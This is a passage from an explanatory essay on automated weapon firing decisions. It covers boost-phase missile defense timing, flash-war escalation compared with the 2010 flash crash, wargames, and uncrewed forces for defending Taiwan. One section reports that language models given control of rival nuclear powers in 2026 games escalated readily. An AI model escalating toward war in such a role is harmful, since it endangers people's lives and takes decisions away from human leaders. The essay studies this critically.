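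Moving the decision to a higher level also had a drawback. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force required Patriot batteries to get its approval before firing, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to wait for approval, so the change effectively took Patriot out of combat. Iraq fired no more missiles that the batteries needed to intercept.

Crews can also misidentify aircraft when no automatic mode is in use. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. Nobody died. The jets had appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown," and the crew took them for anti-ship missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The Navy then spent $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. U.S. Fleet Forces Command blamed poor joint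 training and a crew that did not challenge the mistake forcefully enough.

### A time budget for the boost phase

Patriot crews had about a minute because their target was close. An intercontinental missile takes longer to arrive, about 40 minutes from North Korea to Boston, but a defense that tries to hit it soon after launch has little more time than a Patriot crew. The boost phase, when the missile's engines burn, lasts three to five minutes. Striking during this phase is attractive because the exhaust is bright and the missile has not yet released its warhead and decoys.

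The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2022, revised February 2025) gives the best public estimate of the time available. It models two North Korean missiles, the liquid-fueled Hwasong-15 and the newer, solid-fueled Hwasong-18, which accelerates faster and burns out sooner. An interceptor must arrive before the engines have given the warhead enough speed to reach an American city, so the deadline falls before burnout.

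| | Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) |
|---|---|---|
| Engines burn out | 289 s after launch | about 170 s |
| Sensors detect the launch | 45 s | 30 s |
| The defense can aim an interceptor | 65 s | 45 s |
| Deadline to protect the continental United States | 260 s | 145 s |
| Left for the decision and the interceptor's flight | 195 s | 100 s |

The time in the last row has to cover both the decision and the interceptor's flight. Every second someone spends deciding leaves less time for the flight, so the time available to decide depends on how close the interceptor is. North Korea's air defenses would keep ships and drones 100 to 200 kilometers off its coast. At that distance, an interceptor that reaches five kilometers per second could catch a Hwasong-15 bound for Boston only from a narrow strip of sea, and only if it used all 195 seconds for flight, which would leave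 no time for a decision.

A Hwasong-15 aimed at Los Angeles is easier to stop. The deadline moves to 285 seconds, and defenders could take up to 25 more seconds to decide if they gave up protecting Alaska. But they would not normally know the target that early, so they could not safely plan on having the extra time.

An interceptor launched from any safe position at sea or in the air would arrive too late to stop a Hwasong-18 bound for Boston from the same part of North Korea, even if it were fired at the first possible moment.

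Interceptors in orbit avoid the problem of the coastline, but they circle the Earth, so the defense needs enough of them to have one within reach at all times. Designers can allow more time for a decision by adding interceptors. The panel estimated that against a single Hwasong-15, an automatic system needs at least 400 interceptors, and a system that allows 30 seconds for a decision needs 500. The same 30 seconds raises the number from 1,600 to 3,600 against a single Hwasong-18, and from 16,000 to 36,000 against ten launched together.

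A 30-second pause weakens the defense more against a solid-fuel missile because it takes up a larger part of a shorter flight. The orbital estimates use the later deadlines of 285 and 165 seconds, which leave 220 seconds for the liquid-fuel missile and 120 for the solid-fuel one. The pause uses about a seventh of the longer period and a quarter of the shorter. Each interceptor covers a roughly circular area, so losing a quarter of its reach reduces that area by nearly half. The actual loss is greater because an interceptor needs time to accelerate.

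These figures favor the defense because they assume that every interceptor works, that North Korea uses no countermeasures and that nobody tries to protect Alaska or the northernmost cities of the other states. The panel thought better sensors and machine learning might add some time, but nobody had worked out how much. The panel used "decision time" to mean the time available to check whether the object is an intercontinental missile, another kind of rocket or a deception. Even the more expensive design therefore allows half a minute for these technical checks and no time to wake and consult the president.

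### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered the national missile shield known as Golden Dome in January 2025, and its planned layers include interceptors in orbit. Congress had provided about $22.9 billion for it by April 2026, and the government expected to spend about $185 billion by 2035, according to the program director's written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein* (Guetlein, 2026). The shield would combine many systems, starting with existing radars, Patriot batteries and Aegis ships and adding new sensors and weapons later.

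The space-based interceptors were still in development that April. The Space Force was running a contest that awarded prizes to companies for working technology, and a coalition of companies was building the command software. Guetlein told the senators that the necessary technology already existed and the hard part was combining it. But the physicists' panel expected many of the main problems to remain unsolved for 15 years or longer, even though it studied only North Korea's missiles, a far smaller threat than the Russian and Chinese forces Golden Dome is also meant to counter.

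Cost gives designers a reason to leave out decision time. The panel estimated that 5,500 interceptors, enough to attempt to stop ten Hwasong-15s with a 30-second pause, would initially cost $100 billion to $180 billion, close to the whole Golden Dome budget. The estimate relies on 2012 prices, and cheaper commercial rockets and mass-produced satellites could cut it by a factor of ten or more. But a pause would still require the same proportional increase in interceptors, more than doubling the number needed against solid-fuel missiles.

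Guetlein promised in his testimony that the shield will "expand decision space" and give the president "real options," but he did not explain who, or what, would authorize an interceptor to fire. Former officials were more specific at a February 2026 event, published as CSIS's *Golden Dome One Year In* (2026). Daniel Karbler, a retired general who led the Army's missile defense command, argued that the government must push authority to fire down "to the lowest level possible" because some threats appear without warning. He added that air defenders do not shoot casually. Kari Bingen of CSIS, a Washington research institute, expected the system to match interceptors to targets "at machine speed." Neither proposed removing people, and software can pair weapons with targets while a person keeps the power to fire. But a boost-phase shot may have to be approved so quickly that the lowest possible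 level is the software itself. Congress anticipated this problem in 1987, when it required a human decision for such defenses.

To get around this, a commander could switch on automatic firing when intelligence warns of an attack and switch it off when the danger passes. A person would then make the decision hours before a launch. This arrangement has the same weakness that led to the F/A-18 pilot's death. The commander would have to understand that switching the system on is an order to shoot at whatever meets its criteria, including things nobody anticipated.

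### When stopping something starts a war

Interception destroys an object in flight, while retaliation strikes the country that sent it. Intercepting a real attack does not start a conflict, because the other side has already started it. Retaliation is far more dangerous to automate because it kills people on the ground whether or not the warning was accurate. Launch on warning, in which a country fires its nuclear missiles before any enemy warhead has landed, is a form of retaliation, so the case for automatic interceptors does not support it.

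A side that fires an interceptor by mistake becomes the first to use force, and the danger depends on what the interceptor hits.

A satellite launch is the easiest target to mistake for an attack, because a rocket going to orbit climbs under power much as a long-range missile does. Governments usually announce their launches, and a defense could store the schedule, but someone would have to keep it current. A similar task was missed in 2003, when identification codes that should have been loaded were not. If the defense shot down a rocket, the rocket's owner might also suspect that the attack was deliberate. The physicists noted that interceptors in orbit could reach any satellite, including those in the highest commonly used orbits, so a government that had just lost a rocket could reasonably fear for the satellites its military depends on.

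North Korea tests long-range missiles, and when an interceptor has to be launched, only a rough estimate of the missile's destination is available. Unless the interceptors were based in China or Russia, most would hit a missile bound for the continental United States over Chinese territory. Firing at a North Korean test mistaken for an attack could therefore lead to a confrontation with China.

Even a correct shot could harm a third country. Hitting the booster may leave the warhead intact, and it could then fall short and explode in China, Russia or Canada. The American Physical Society considers this less serious than it sounds because the warhead would fall during a nuclear war and would probably land in a thinly populated area. The first reason does not apply if a single missile was launched by accident, because no war would be under way and the falling warhead could start one.

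Shooting down a crewed aircraft is probably the most likely route to war, because people die and it keeps happening. Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American F-15E fighters in March 2026, early in the US war with Iran (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). Neither that incident nor the ones in 2003 led to fighting between the countries involved, because they were on the same side. After the Tornado was lost, British and American investigators shared wreckage data and witness statements. Iran, by contrast, regarded the downing of Flight 655 as a deliberate attack. An adversary whose pilot dies will also have to judge the other side's intentions without shared evidence, possibly during a crisis.

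### Do defenses buy leaders time?

The best argument for a missile shield is that it would give a president more time to decide whether to retaliate. Karbler imagined China firing one missile at the United States to test American resolve before invading Taiwan. With no defense, a president would face a destroyed target, perhaps many deaths, and intense pressure to hit back. If an interceptor stopped the missile, the president could find out who fired it and why before choosing a response. The same would be true of an accidental launch. At the CSIS event, Tom Karako added that even a limited shield would make a small attack less tempting, since the attacker could no longer count on one or two missiles getting through.

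The argument that interceptors give a president more time is persuasive for small attacks, but the extra time comes only after the interceptor has fired. In the boost phase, the president gains hours because the system fires without allowing the seconds someone would need to check the target. If the alarm was false, the United States will have shot down another country's rocket, and the president will have to explain why.

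The physicists argue that a missile defense gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect, because a single nuclear warhead that gets through could kill a million people. They also argue that rivals begin building more missiles to overcome a defense right away. Bingen disputes this second claim, pointing out that Russia and China developed new ways to reach the United States during two decades in which it kept only 44 long-range interceptors. Melissa Dalton, a former Pentagon official, suggested that Golden Dome could push both countries into talks. Even if Bingen and Dalton are right, a president might not be able to rely on the shield in a crisis, and a president who doubted it would feel nearly as much pressure to act quickly as one who had none.

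Missile defense can provide most of its benefit without automatic firing. After the engines stop, a warhead from North Korea coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, and the 44 interceptors in Alaska and California are designed to hit it during that time. A person has time to examine the track, wait for a second sensor to confirm it and then approve the shot. But decoys coast alongside the warhead and are hard to tell apart from it, which is the main reason engineers want to strike during the boost phase, while the engines are still burning.

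## How opposing automated systems could escalate faster than people can intervene

The Patriot accidents of 2003 involved an automated system on only one side, and the allied aircraft it hit did not fire back. If two rival militaries both field weapons that can fire without a person's approval, each weapon could respond to the other's fire as its programmers intended, and the exchange could escalate before anyone in authority knew it had begun. Writers on military technology call this a "flash war."

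### The argument

Paul Scharre, the writer most closely associated with the idea, starts from competition over speed. A force that reacts faster may beat a slower one even if it makes worse decisions, so each military feels pressure to match the other. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, Scharre quoted Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States would respond if competitors "go to Terminators" whose decisions are bad but faster. Once both sides have taken people out of routine firing decisions, commanders can change the systems' general instructions but cannot step in during an exchange of fire.

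People can also follow vague orders. Scharre gives the example of an order to use force in self-defense but not to start a war, which most officers would understand even if they could not define it. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. The crew had been out of contact with Moscow for two days, and many aboard thought they were under attack. They had nuclear torpedoes and advance permission to use them. Leys's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* recounts that the second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, did not believe the Americans were attacking and refused his consent. A program that counted explosions near the hull could easily have classified them as an attack.

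The first shot of a flash war might be an accident. Deeks (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force*, quotes a newspaper's scenario in which a soldier on the Estonian–Russian border trips and fires his rifle, and two patrol robots kill or injure a dozen people. The shots that follow an accident are harder to classify because someone wrote the rule behind each of them, but nobody intended the combined result. Strategists call this inadvertent escalation.

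Scharre thinks large-scale war at machine speed may be several decades away, and notes that automatic firing is now mostly limited to missile defense. A small clash at that speed could happen sooner. Leys cites Scharre's warning that governments normally wary of autonomous weapons may be more willing to deploy them in a crisis, to keep their soldiers out of danger. Those governments would then be introducing the weapons when a mistaken shot could do the most harm.

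### The stock-market crash of May 6, 2010

The term "flash war" comes from the "flash crash," when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of the official investigation.

At 2:32 p.m., with investors already nervous about Greek debt, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track an index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many. This time it used a program set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

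High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade in fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them. Their trades raised the volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. Both systems were working as designed. Between 2:41 and 2:45:27 the price fell by more than 5 percent. In the last 15 seconds the high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts, many of them with one another, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

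At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds, and prices steadied when trading resumed. According to CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders, and the contract then rose by more than 40 points in three minutes. The pause worked because it gave buyers time to return, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

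People still dispute the cause. CME Group objected that the fund made less than 5 percent of the sales in the steepest three and a half minutes. Five years later, US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with misleading the market by placing orders he planned to cancel. Investigators argued for years over a market that records every order, so two hostile militaries with separate, secret records would probably find it much harder to agree on who started a firefight.

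### Markets have a referee

The exchange could halt all E-Mini trading at once because every trade ran through its computers, but no third party has that power over two navies. Scharre makes this point in the interview and in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), which contrasts the market's automatic "circuit breakers" with battlefields, which have none.

Market authorities could also undo some of the damage, which would be impossible after an attack that sank a ship. In the 20 minutes around the crash, buyers and sellers made over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent away from their earlier levels, some at a penny a share and others at $100,000. The exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator canceled all of these trades that evening.

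Many of those absurd prices arose because trading firms' systems paused without coordination. The firms had programmed them to stop when prices moved too far, and so many stopped at about the same time that some shares had no real buyers left. A military that pauses alone faces a different risk, because its opponent may keep shooting.

Markets also tend to correct themselves, since buyers step in when prices fall far enough. Fear and ammunition shortages can slow a battle, but less reliably.

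The analogy with a stock market flash crash exaggerates the danger in one respect. An order to sell shares arrives almost instantly, while a cruise missile flying just below the speed of sound needs more than five minutes to cover 100 kilometers. A flash war is therefore most plausible where the weapons are close together, or where distance hardly matters, as with cyberattacks and lasers. If opposing fleets were hundreds of kilometers apart, people would have some time to think, provided they knew what was happening.

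### A model of two sides answering each other

Simple arithmetic shows what determines whether an exchange grows. Suppose one side answers each attack with *a* times the intensity of what it has just suffered, and the other side answers with *b* times. Count one reply from each side as an exchange. Then:

intensity after *n* exchanges = (*ab*)ⁿ × starting intensity

The numbers below are illustrative. Nobody has measured *a* or *b* for a real force.

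| *a* | *b* | *ab* | Intensity after ten exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | about 38 times the start |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 | about two-thirds of the start |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | about 0.12 times the start |

If each exchange takes 30 seconds, an officer who stepped in after two minutes would find the fighting about four times as intense as when it began. After five minutes, or ten exchanges, it would be 38 times as intense.

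The formula does not include speed, so ten exchanges lead to the same figure of 38 whether they take five minutes or ten days. Over ten days, however, a president can order the fleet to hold fire, which changes *a*. In five minutes, *a* and *b* probably stay at the values programmers and commanders set.

The fighting dies down when *ab*, the product of the two sides' retaliation factors, is below 1, so one side can stop the escalation by itself. Against an opponent who responds at 1.2, it must keep its own factor below about 0.83, consistently striking back with less force than it received. Few militaries would choose to do that, and the standing US rules allow a response that exceeds the threat in means and intensity. Even a policy of equal retaliation may not be safe, because a system that overestimates the damage it has suffered by 20 percent would respond at a factor of 1.2.

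The model treats intensity as a single quantity, though destroying a drone and killing 300 sailors are different kinds of event. It leaves out travel time, limited ammunition, allies, and leaders who escalate on purpose. It also does not distinguish interception from return fire. A force whose automatic systems only intercept missiles has a factor close to zero, so the model applies to automatic fire at the ships, aircraft and bases that launched the attack.

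### How often would a machine fire by mistake?

An exchange of fire could begin with a mistaken shot. Suppose, with inputs that are also illustrative, that rival navies keep a total of 1,000 automated systems on patrol, each system encounters 20 foreign ships, aircraft or drones a day, and a system wrongly opens fire in one encounter per million. Over 90 days, the systems would have 1.8 million encounters and an expected 1.8 false engagements. The chance of at least one would be 1 − e^(−1.8), or about 83 percent.

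One error in a million encounters would be an excellent record. In 2003, Patriot shot down friendly aircraft about once in every 20,000 missions. Missions are not the same as encounters, but at that rate the imaginary navies would have about 90 false engagements in three months. To keep the chance of even one below 1 percent over that period, they would need an error rate of about one in 180 million. Testing could not establish a rate that low. Even 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a million would require about three million realistic encounters without an error.

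The 83 percent figure assumes that errors happen independently, but machines with the same software tend to fail together. If errors came in batches of ten, the expected number would still be 1.8, while the chance of any error would fall to about 16 percent. But a batch would be more dangerous than a single error, because ten boats opening fire at once would look like a planned attack.

Most false engagements would not start a war. If one in 100 did, the risk of war would be about 7 percent a year under these assumptions. The share of false engagements that start a war affects the risk as much as the error rate does, and it is the one of the two that wargames can provide some evidence about.

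### People playing machines

No flash war has happened, and Horowitz (2026) concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that militaries have begun putting AI into nuclear forces too recently for anyone to measure its effect on the risk of war. Much of the evidence on fast-moving crises therefore comes from games.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues for the research institute RAND, drew on a wargame about whether machine-speed decisions lead to machine-speed escalation. The game was set in a future where China dominated its region while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it. Every side had autonomous systems. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong recalled that the team had wondered whether robots might destroy only each other while nobody cared. Instead,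 the fighting spread until people died, which "really raised the temperature." The machines escalated in ways that the players did not expect and could not manage.

The players also changed how autonomous their systems were to show resolve. Governments have long made threats more believable by giving up some of their ability to hold back, and switching weapons to automatic does this. The people most eager to look firm in a crisis therefore have a reason to remove the human check. RAND expected machines to be poor at interpreting signals, especially an opponent's attempts to calm things down. In the model's terms, one side could lower its factor to make peace without the other side's software detecting the change.

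A wargame like this can reveal a way for war to start that planners had not thought of, but it can't show how likely that is, because the designers and players decided how the imaginary machines behaved. Real systems might be more cautious, or might fail in ways that none of them imagined.

### Language models as players

More recently, researchers have let AI make the decisions. An early example, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), gave 107 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China in which an AI weapon set to fire automatically misfired and killed Chinese personnel. The researchers then had language models simulate the experts. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed significantly on particular actions. Much more capable models have since replaced the ones tested, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

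In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London put newer models in charge of rival nuclear powers in games and found that they escalated readily. One possible reason is that the strategy texts models learn from contain much more reasoning about how to escalate than about how to back down. An article in War on the Rocks responded with games whose players had no specified goals and could write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. The results suggested that the escalation may come from the objectives a game sets rather than from the models. The article covers three cases with only a few runs each, and acknowledges that its results do not show which explanation is right or which of the two changes mattered.

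The distinction may not reassure a real government, since a commander who put a model in charge of a battle would certainly give it an objective. But these experiments test an AI that deliberates like a head of state, while the software that fires a ship's gun follows its rules without reasoning about deterrence or considering alternatives. Games between language models are therefore more relevant to AI as an adviser, or perhaps as a future commander of drone fleets, than to automatic weapons already in service.

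### Do uncrewed losses calm a crisis?

There is a good case that machines make crises safer. If an enemy destroys a drone, nobody is killed or captured, and the government that lost it can let the matter drop. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

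The two incidents differed in other ways, so the experiment in *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) varied only the aircraft. Twenty-eight people with military experience played in seven teams. Each team acted as a US planning cell and had 30 minutes to respond after the fictional state of Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance plane over a neighboring ally. Four teams learned that the plane was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died.

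All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes whatever they lost, the chance that they would be the three that lost a crew is one in 35. An Army colonel on one of those three teams said, "The gloves are off." The teams that lost a drone joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." The drone teams preferred measures such as a diplomatic protest, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force.

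Seven teams are too few for firm conclusions, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers. They chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued. This suggests that officers regard an attack on a crewed aircraft as more serious whether or not anyone dies.

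The experiments provide good evidence about how American officers react to losing one cheap, aging drone. Civilian leaders or officers from other countries might respond differently. Lin-Greenberg expects states to become less patient if losses mount, particularly if they have few drones. A separate game in the same study found that leaders may be more likely to shoot down a drone when they expect no retaliation. Crises could then contain more shooting incidents, each less dangerous, and the experiments do not establish whether the total risk would rise or fall.

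These findings can be reconciled with the RAND game. After Lin-Greenberg's teams lost a machine, people had half an hour to decide whether it was worth fighting over. In a flash war, software would choose the response, and it would treat crewed and uncrewed losses alike unless someone had programmed it to distinguish them. In the RAND game, people were eventually killed, and the calming effect of uncrewed losses no longer applied after that.

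Horowitz also suggests that leaders who understand the risks of AI might handle it with extra care. People often trust a new technology more than its performance warrants at first, so they stop looking for errors. Later the technology may improve faster than its reputation, and people trust it too little. If military AI follows this pattern, the greatest danger would come soon after a system enters service, before its users have had much chance to see it fail.

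### Ways to interrupt an exchange

With no outside authority to halt the fighting, each side has to build safeguards into its own systems. The simplest is a delay before firing, but that would endanger a ship with a missile seconds away. A navy could let its systems intercept missiles immediately but make them wait before firing at whoever launched them. If both sides waited ten minutes before each round of return fire, ten exchanges would take more than three hours instead of five minutes, leaving enough time to alert a president. Even one side's delay would slow the exchange, as long as the other side was responding to attacks and had not decided to launch a general assault.

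A limit on the number of shots would resemble the market's pause more closely. An uncrewed boat would fire a few times, then stop until a person switched it back on. An enemy who discovered the limit could use it up with decoys, so this safeguard is better suited to a boat alone at sea than to one protecting a crowded ship.

Leys includes "first-blow absorption" by swarms among proposed rules for crises. A swarm can absorb a first attack better than a warship can, since it may lose several craft and still do its job. Horowitz makes the related argument that the more confident a government is that its nuclear forces would survive an attack, the less reason it has to take dangerous risks with AI. The same probably applies to conventional forces. A navy is under less pressure to have its forward drones shoot quickly if it has enough in reserve to withstand losing them.

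Geographic buffers reduce the number of encounters. If the imaginary navies kept their systems far enough apart to meet two foreign craft a day instead of 20, the chance of a false engagement in 90 days would fall from 83 percent to about 16 percent. Buffers are hardest to arrange in narrow or disputed waters, where the two sides are most likely to meet and may not agree on where the boundary lies. Rules of the road could help there, for instance by limiting how close one uncrewed craft may come to another. Breaking Defense reported that experts who tried out such rules in a tabletop game run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution thought the United States should take the lead on them even if China did not agree.

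A hotline between capitals would be of little use during a five-minute exchange of fire. It would be more useful afterward, when each government is deciding whether the other meant to attack, but only if both sides are willing to talk. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary.

Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement to prepare for such conversations. It would be modeled on the Cold War Incidents at Sea Agreement between the US and Soviet navies and would give governments a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. Officers who had already discussed how a type of drone behaves would be more likely to recognize a malfunction.

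### The US–China steps of 2026

The United States and China have begun to build something of this kind. The US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. After Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control," as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

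Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific commitment to always involve humans in military decisions made with AI. This would go well beyond the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But according to Voice of America's November report *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, no written statement released after the talks included this commitment.

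The effect of the promise would depend on what "involved" means. It could mean that a person approves every shot, or only that a person switched the system on a week earlier. The Pentagon already accepts a decision to deploy a weapon as an exercise of human judgment. By that standard, both navies could leave their weapons on automatic within range of each other and still keep the promise.

The incident channel has a more definite use, since a government whose drone had fired by mistake could use it to say so before the other side retaliated. The other side would have to decide whether to believe it. The most convincing proof would be the drone's records, but those could also reveal how it chooses its targets. Few militaries would give them to a rival during a crisis.

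## Uncrewed forces placed in advance for the defense of Taiwan

Taiwan governs itself, but China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. For decades the United States has avoided saying whether it would fight to prevent this. An invasion fleet would have to cross a strait about 170 kilometers wide, and American and Taiwanese planners hope to stop it there with thousands of drones, uncrewed boats and undersea craft. Many of these would need to be near the strait before the fleet sailed, and to keep attacking after jamming cut them off from their commanders. To have such a force ready, a government would have to decide where to put it and what it may fire at before knowing what China would do.

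### The hellscape

In June 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, told The Washington Post, "I want to turn the Taiwan Strait into an unmanned hellscape." The details of the plan are secret, but according to the Taipei Times (2024), it would send in thousands of uncrewed craft as soon as a Chinese invasion force began to move. Paparo expected them to make the Chinese military miserable for a month while American, Taiwanese and partner forces prepared a full response.

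Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) set out a detailed public version of this defense in *Hellscape for Taiwan*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. They propose that Taiwan run it because its forces are close enough to use small, cheap drones. American drones would need a longer range and would therefore cost more.

| Distance from Taiwan | Main weapons | How they find targets |
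|---|---|---|
| 80 to 40 km | Long-range attack drones, armed boats, undersea craft, cruise missiles | Their own sensors; they attack any ship they meet |
| 40 to 5 km | Sea mines and attack drones | Minefields slow the landing craft, and drones attack them |
| Last 5 km | Small drones, rockets, short-range missiles | Soldiers can see the ships |
| The beach | Small drones, mines, anti-tank missiles | Soldiers can see the troops and vehicles |

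People have the most control near the shore, where a soldier can look at a landing craft and pick it as a target. Farther out, the plan involves little choosing among ships. Boats would follow preplanned routes and attack what they found inside "kill boxes," areas where commanders had cleared them to fire. An undersea craft might count passing ships and let the first few go to improve its chance of hitting a more valuable one. Pettyjohn and Campbell point out that none of this requires a very intelligent weapon. But a ship's purpose is also hardest to determine in the outer zone.

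The plan needs a very large number of weapons. By its own estimate, a raid of 100 attack drones and 50 Harpoon cruise missiles would damage about ten ships, and the drones would account for only two or three of them. China has more than 140 large surface warships, plus landing ships and the civilian vessels it would borrow.

### What the two governments have bought

The main American effort began in August 2023 as Replicator, which was supposed to field thousands of uncrewed systems within two years, all cheap enough for the military to accept losing them. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) lists the Switchblade 600, a drone that circles until it dives into a target, and the Altius-600, a drone that can launch from aircraft, vehicles or ships. By the deadline the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of systems, though officials told MeriTalk that thousands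 more were on contract. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones at once, according to Responsible Statecraft.

Replicator then moved to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under US Special Operations Command (The Washington Times, 2025). The group concentrates on larger attack drones, while the Pentagon buys small ones through a program called Drone Dominance. In September 2026 the Pentagon planned to order about 60,000 drones from the winners of that program's second competition (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*).

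The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command would bring these scattered efforts under one four-star officer by October 1, 2027. The command needs new legislation, but if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary," according to a November 30 Pentagon memo reported by Vincent.

The Pentagon is buying uncrewed weapons faster than it is deciding how to use them. The Navy created a center to develop ways of using them only in September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Navy creates warfighting development center in Virginia*). Three months earlier, House lawmakers had used a draft of the FY2027 defense bill to press the Navy for a clear strategy on drone boats (Williams, 2026, *House lawmakers want the Navy to deploy drone boats faster*). Some members of Congress have complained that they could not find out what Replicator was buying or how commanders would use it. The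 director of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group testified to the Senate in March 2026 about speeding up development and production, but did not discuss who could order the weapons to fire (Marks, 2026, *Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks*).

Taiwan is further behind. Pettyjohn and Campbell put its output at 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year, against a goal of 180,000 a year by 2028. They found no discussion of uncrewed boats or undersea craft in what Taiwan has published about its drone plans. President Lai Ching-te proposed a special defense budget of NT$1.25 trillion (about US$40 billion), of which about NT$900 billion would go to American systems and NT$300 billion to Taiwanese ones. Washington had already cleared the sale of 291 armed Altius drones and 720 small Switchblades, according to FlightGlobal. In December 2025 it proposed an $11 billion package that included more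 Altius drones. A Taiwanese hellscape would therefore depend heavily on American equipment, at least at first.

### Why the plan requires early decisions

An invasion fleet moving at 15 knots would cross the Taiwan Strait in about six hours. An uncrewed boat moving at 25 knots would cover about 280 kilometers in that time. These speeds are illustrative. Guam is roughly 2,700 kilometers from Taiwan, so a boat based there would need more than two days. Unless the boats were already nearby, officials would have to send them before the fleet sailed, on a warning that an invasion might be coming.

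Small drones are even harder to get within range. The C-100, another Replicator purchase, has a range of a little more than 10 kilometers. CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) recommended that the United States consider storing short- and medium-range drones on Taiwan in peacetime, because delivering them during a war would be dangerous and would tie up transport aircraft and ships that other forces needed. It added that officials must weigh this benefit against the "geostrategic risk." Beijing could treat an American arsenal on the island as a reason to act sooner. The arsenal would also be an easy target, since China has about a thousand short-range ballistic missiles that can reach Taiwan in eight minutes.

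China would probably open an invasion by attacking satellites, jamming GPS and cutting Taiwan's networks, so a drone that needed a remote pilot might be useless within minutes. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, published at Harvard in February 2025, concludes that the defense would need weapons able to complete a mission with no human contact. It estimated that these were at least five years away. AI has advanced quickly since then, but the Belfer Center was also worried about batteries and a shortage of realistic training data. Its estimate was for machines that could interpret the intentions of the ships around them. Pettyjohn and Campbell's boats would only need to find a ship inside a box, so they could be ready much sooner. Whether they attacked the right ships would depend almost entirely on the people who drew the box and decided when it applied.

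Jamming also affects when commanders arm the boats. If the boats need a signal before they may fire, jamming that starts before the signal is sent might block it. A commander who expects to lose contact therefore has a reason to arm them while the links still work, possibly before anyone has attacked.

### Naval mines and the port of Haiphong

Navies have left weapons to act without an operator for well over a century. The best-known American case is the mining of Haiphong, North Vietnam's main port. On the evening of May 8, 1972, while President Nixon announced on television that the United States was mining North Vietnam's harbors, aircraft from the carrier USS Coral Sea dropped 36 mines in the approaches to Haiphong. Timers kept the mines inactive for three days so that foreign ships could leave. A few did, but most stayed and were trapped until the following year.

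Nixon made the main decisions personally. He ordered the mines laid, and they became dangerous after an announced delay. From then on, a mine would explode if a ship's captain chose to sail past it. Nixon said he would end the operation once American prisoners were returned and there was an internationally supervised ceasefire, but nobody could switch the mines off by radio. After the peace agreement of January 1973, the US Navy spent about six months clearing the ports, even though many of the mines had already shut down on preset timers.

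Nixon told congressional leaders about the mining shortly before the broadcast and did not ask Congress for a vote. A soldier, Ernest DaCosta, challenged the mining in court, arguing that the president could not order such an escalation alone. In 1973 a federal appeals court held that judges were not equipped to decide the question.

The mining of Haiphong gives only limited support to the idea that a president can responsibly leave weapons to act without further orders. The United States had been fighting North Vietnam for years, so the mines could not start that war, although they did risk a clash with the Soviet Union and China, whose ships used the port. Everyone also knew where the mines were. The Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines requires governments that stop watching over anchored mines to announce the danger zones as soon as military needs permit. An armed uncrewed boat,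 by contrast, can search for its target, and a navy might keep its kill box secret to surprise the enemy.

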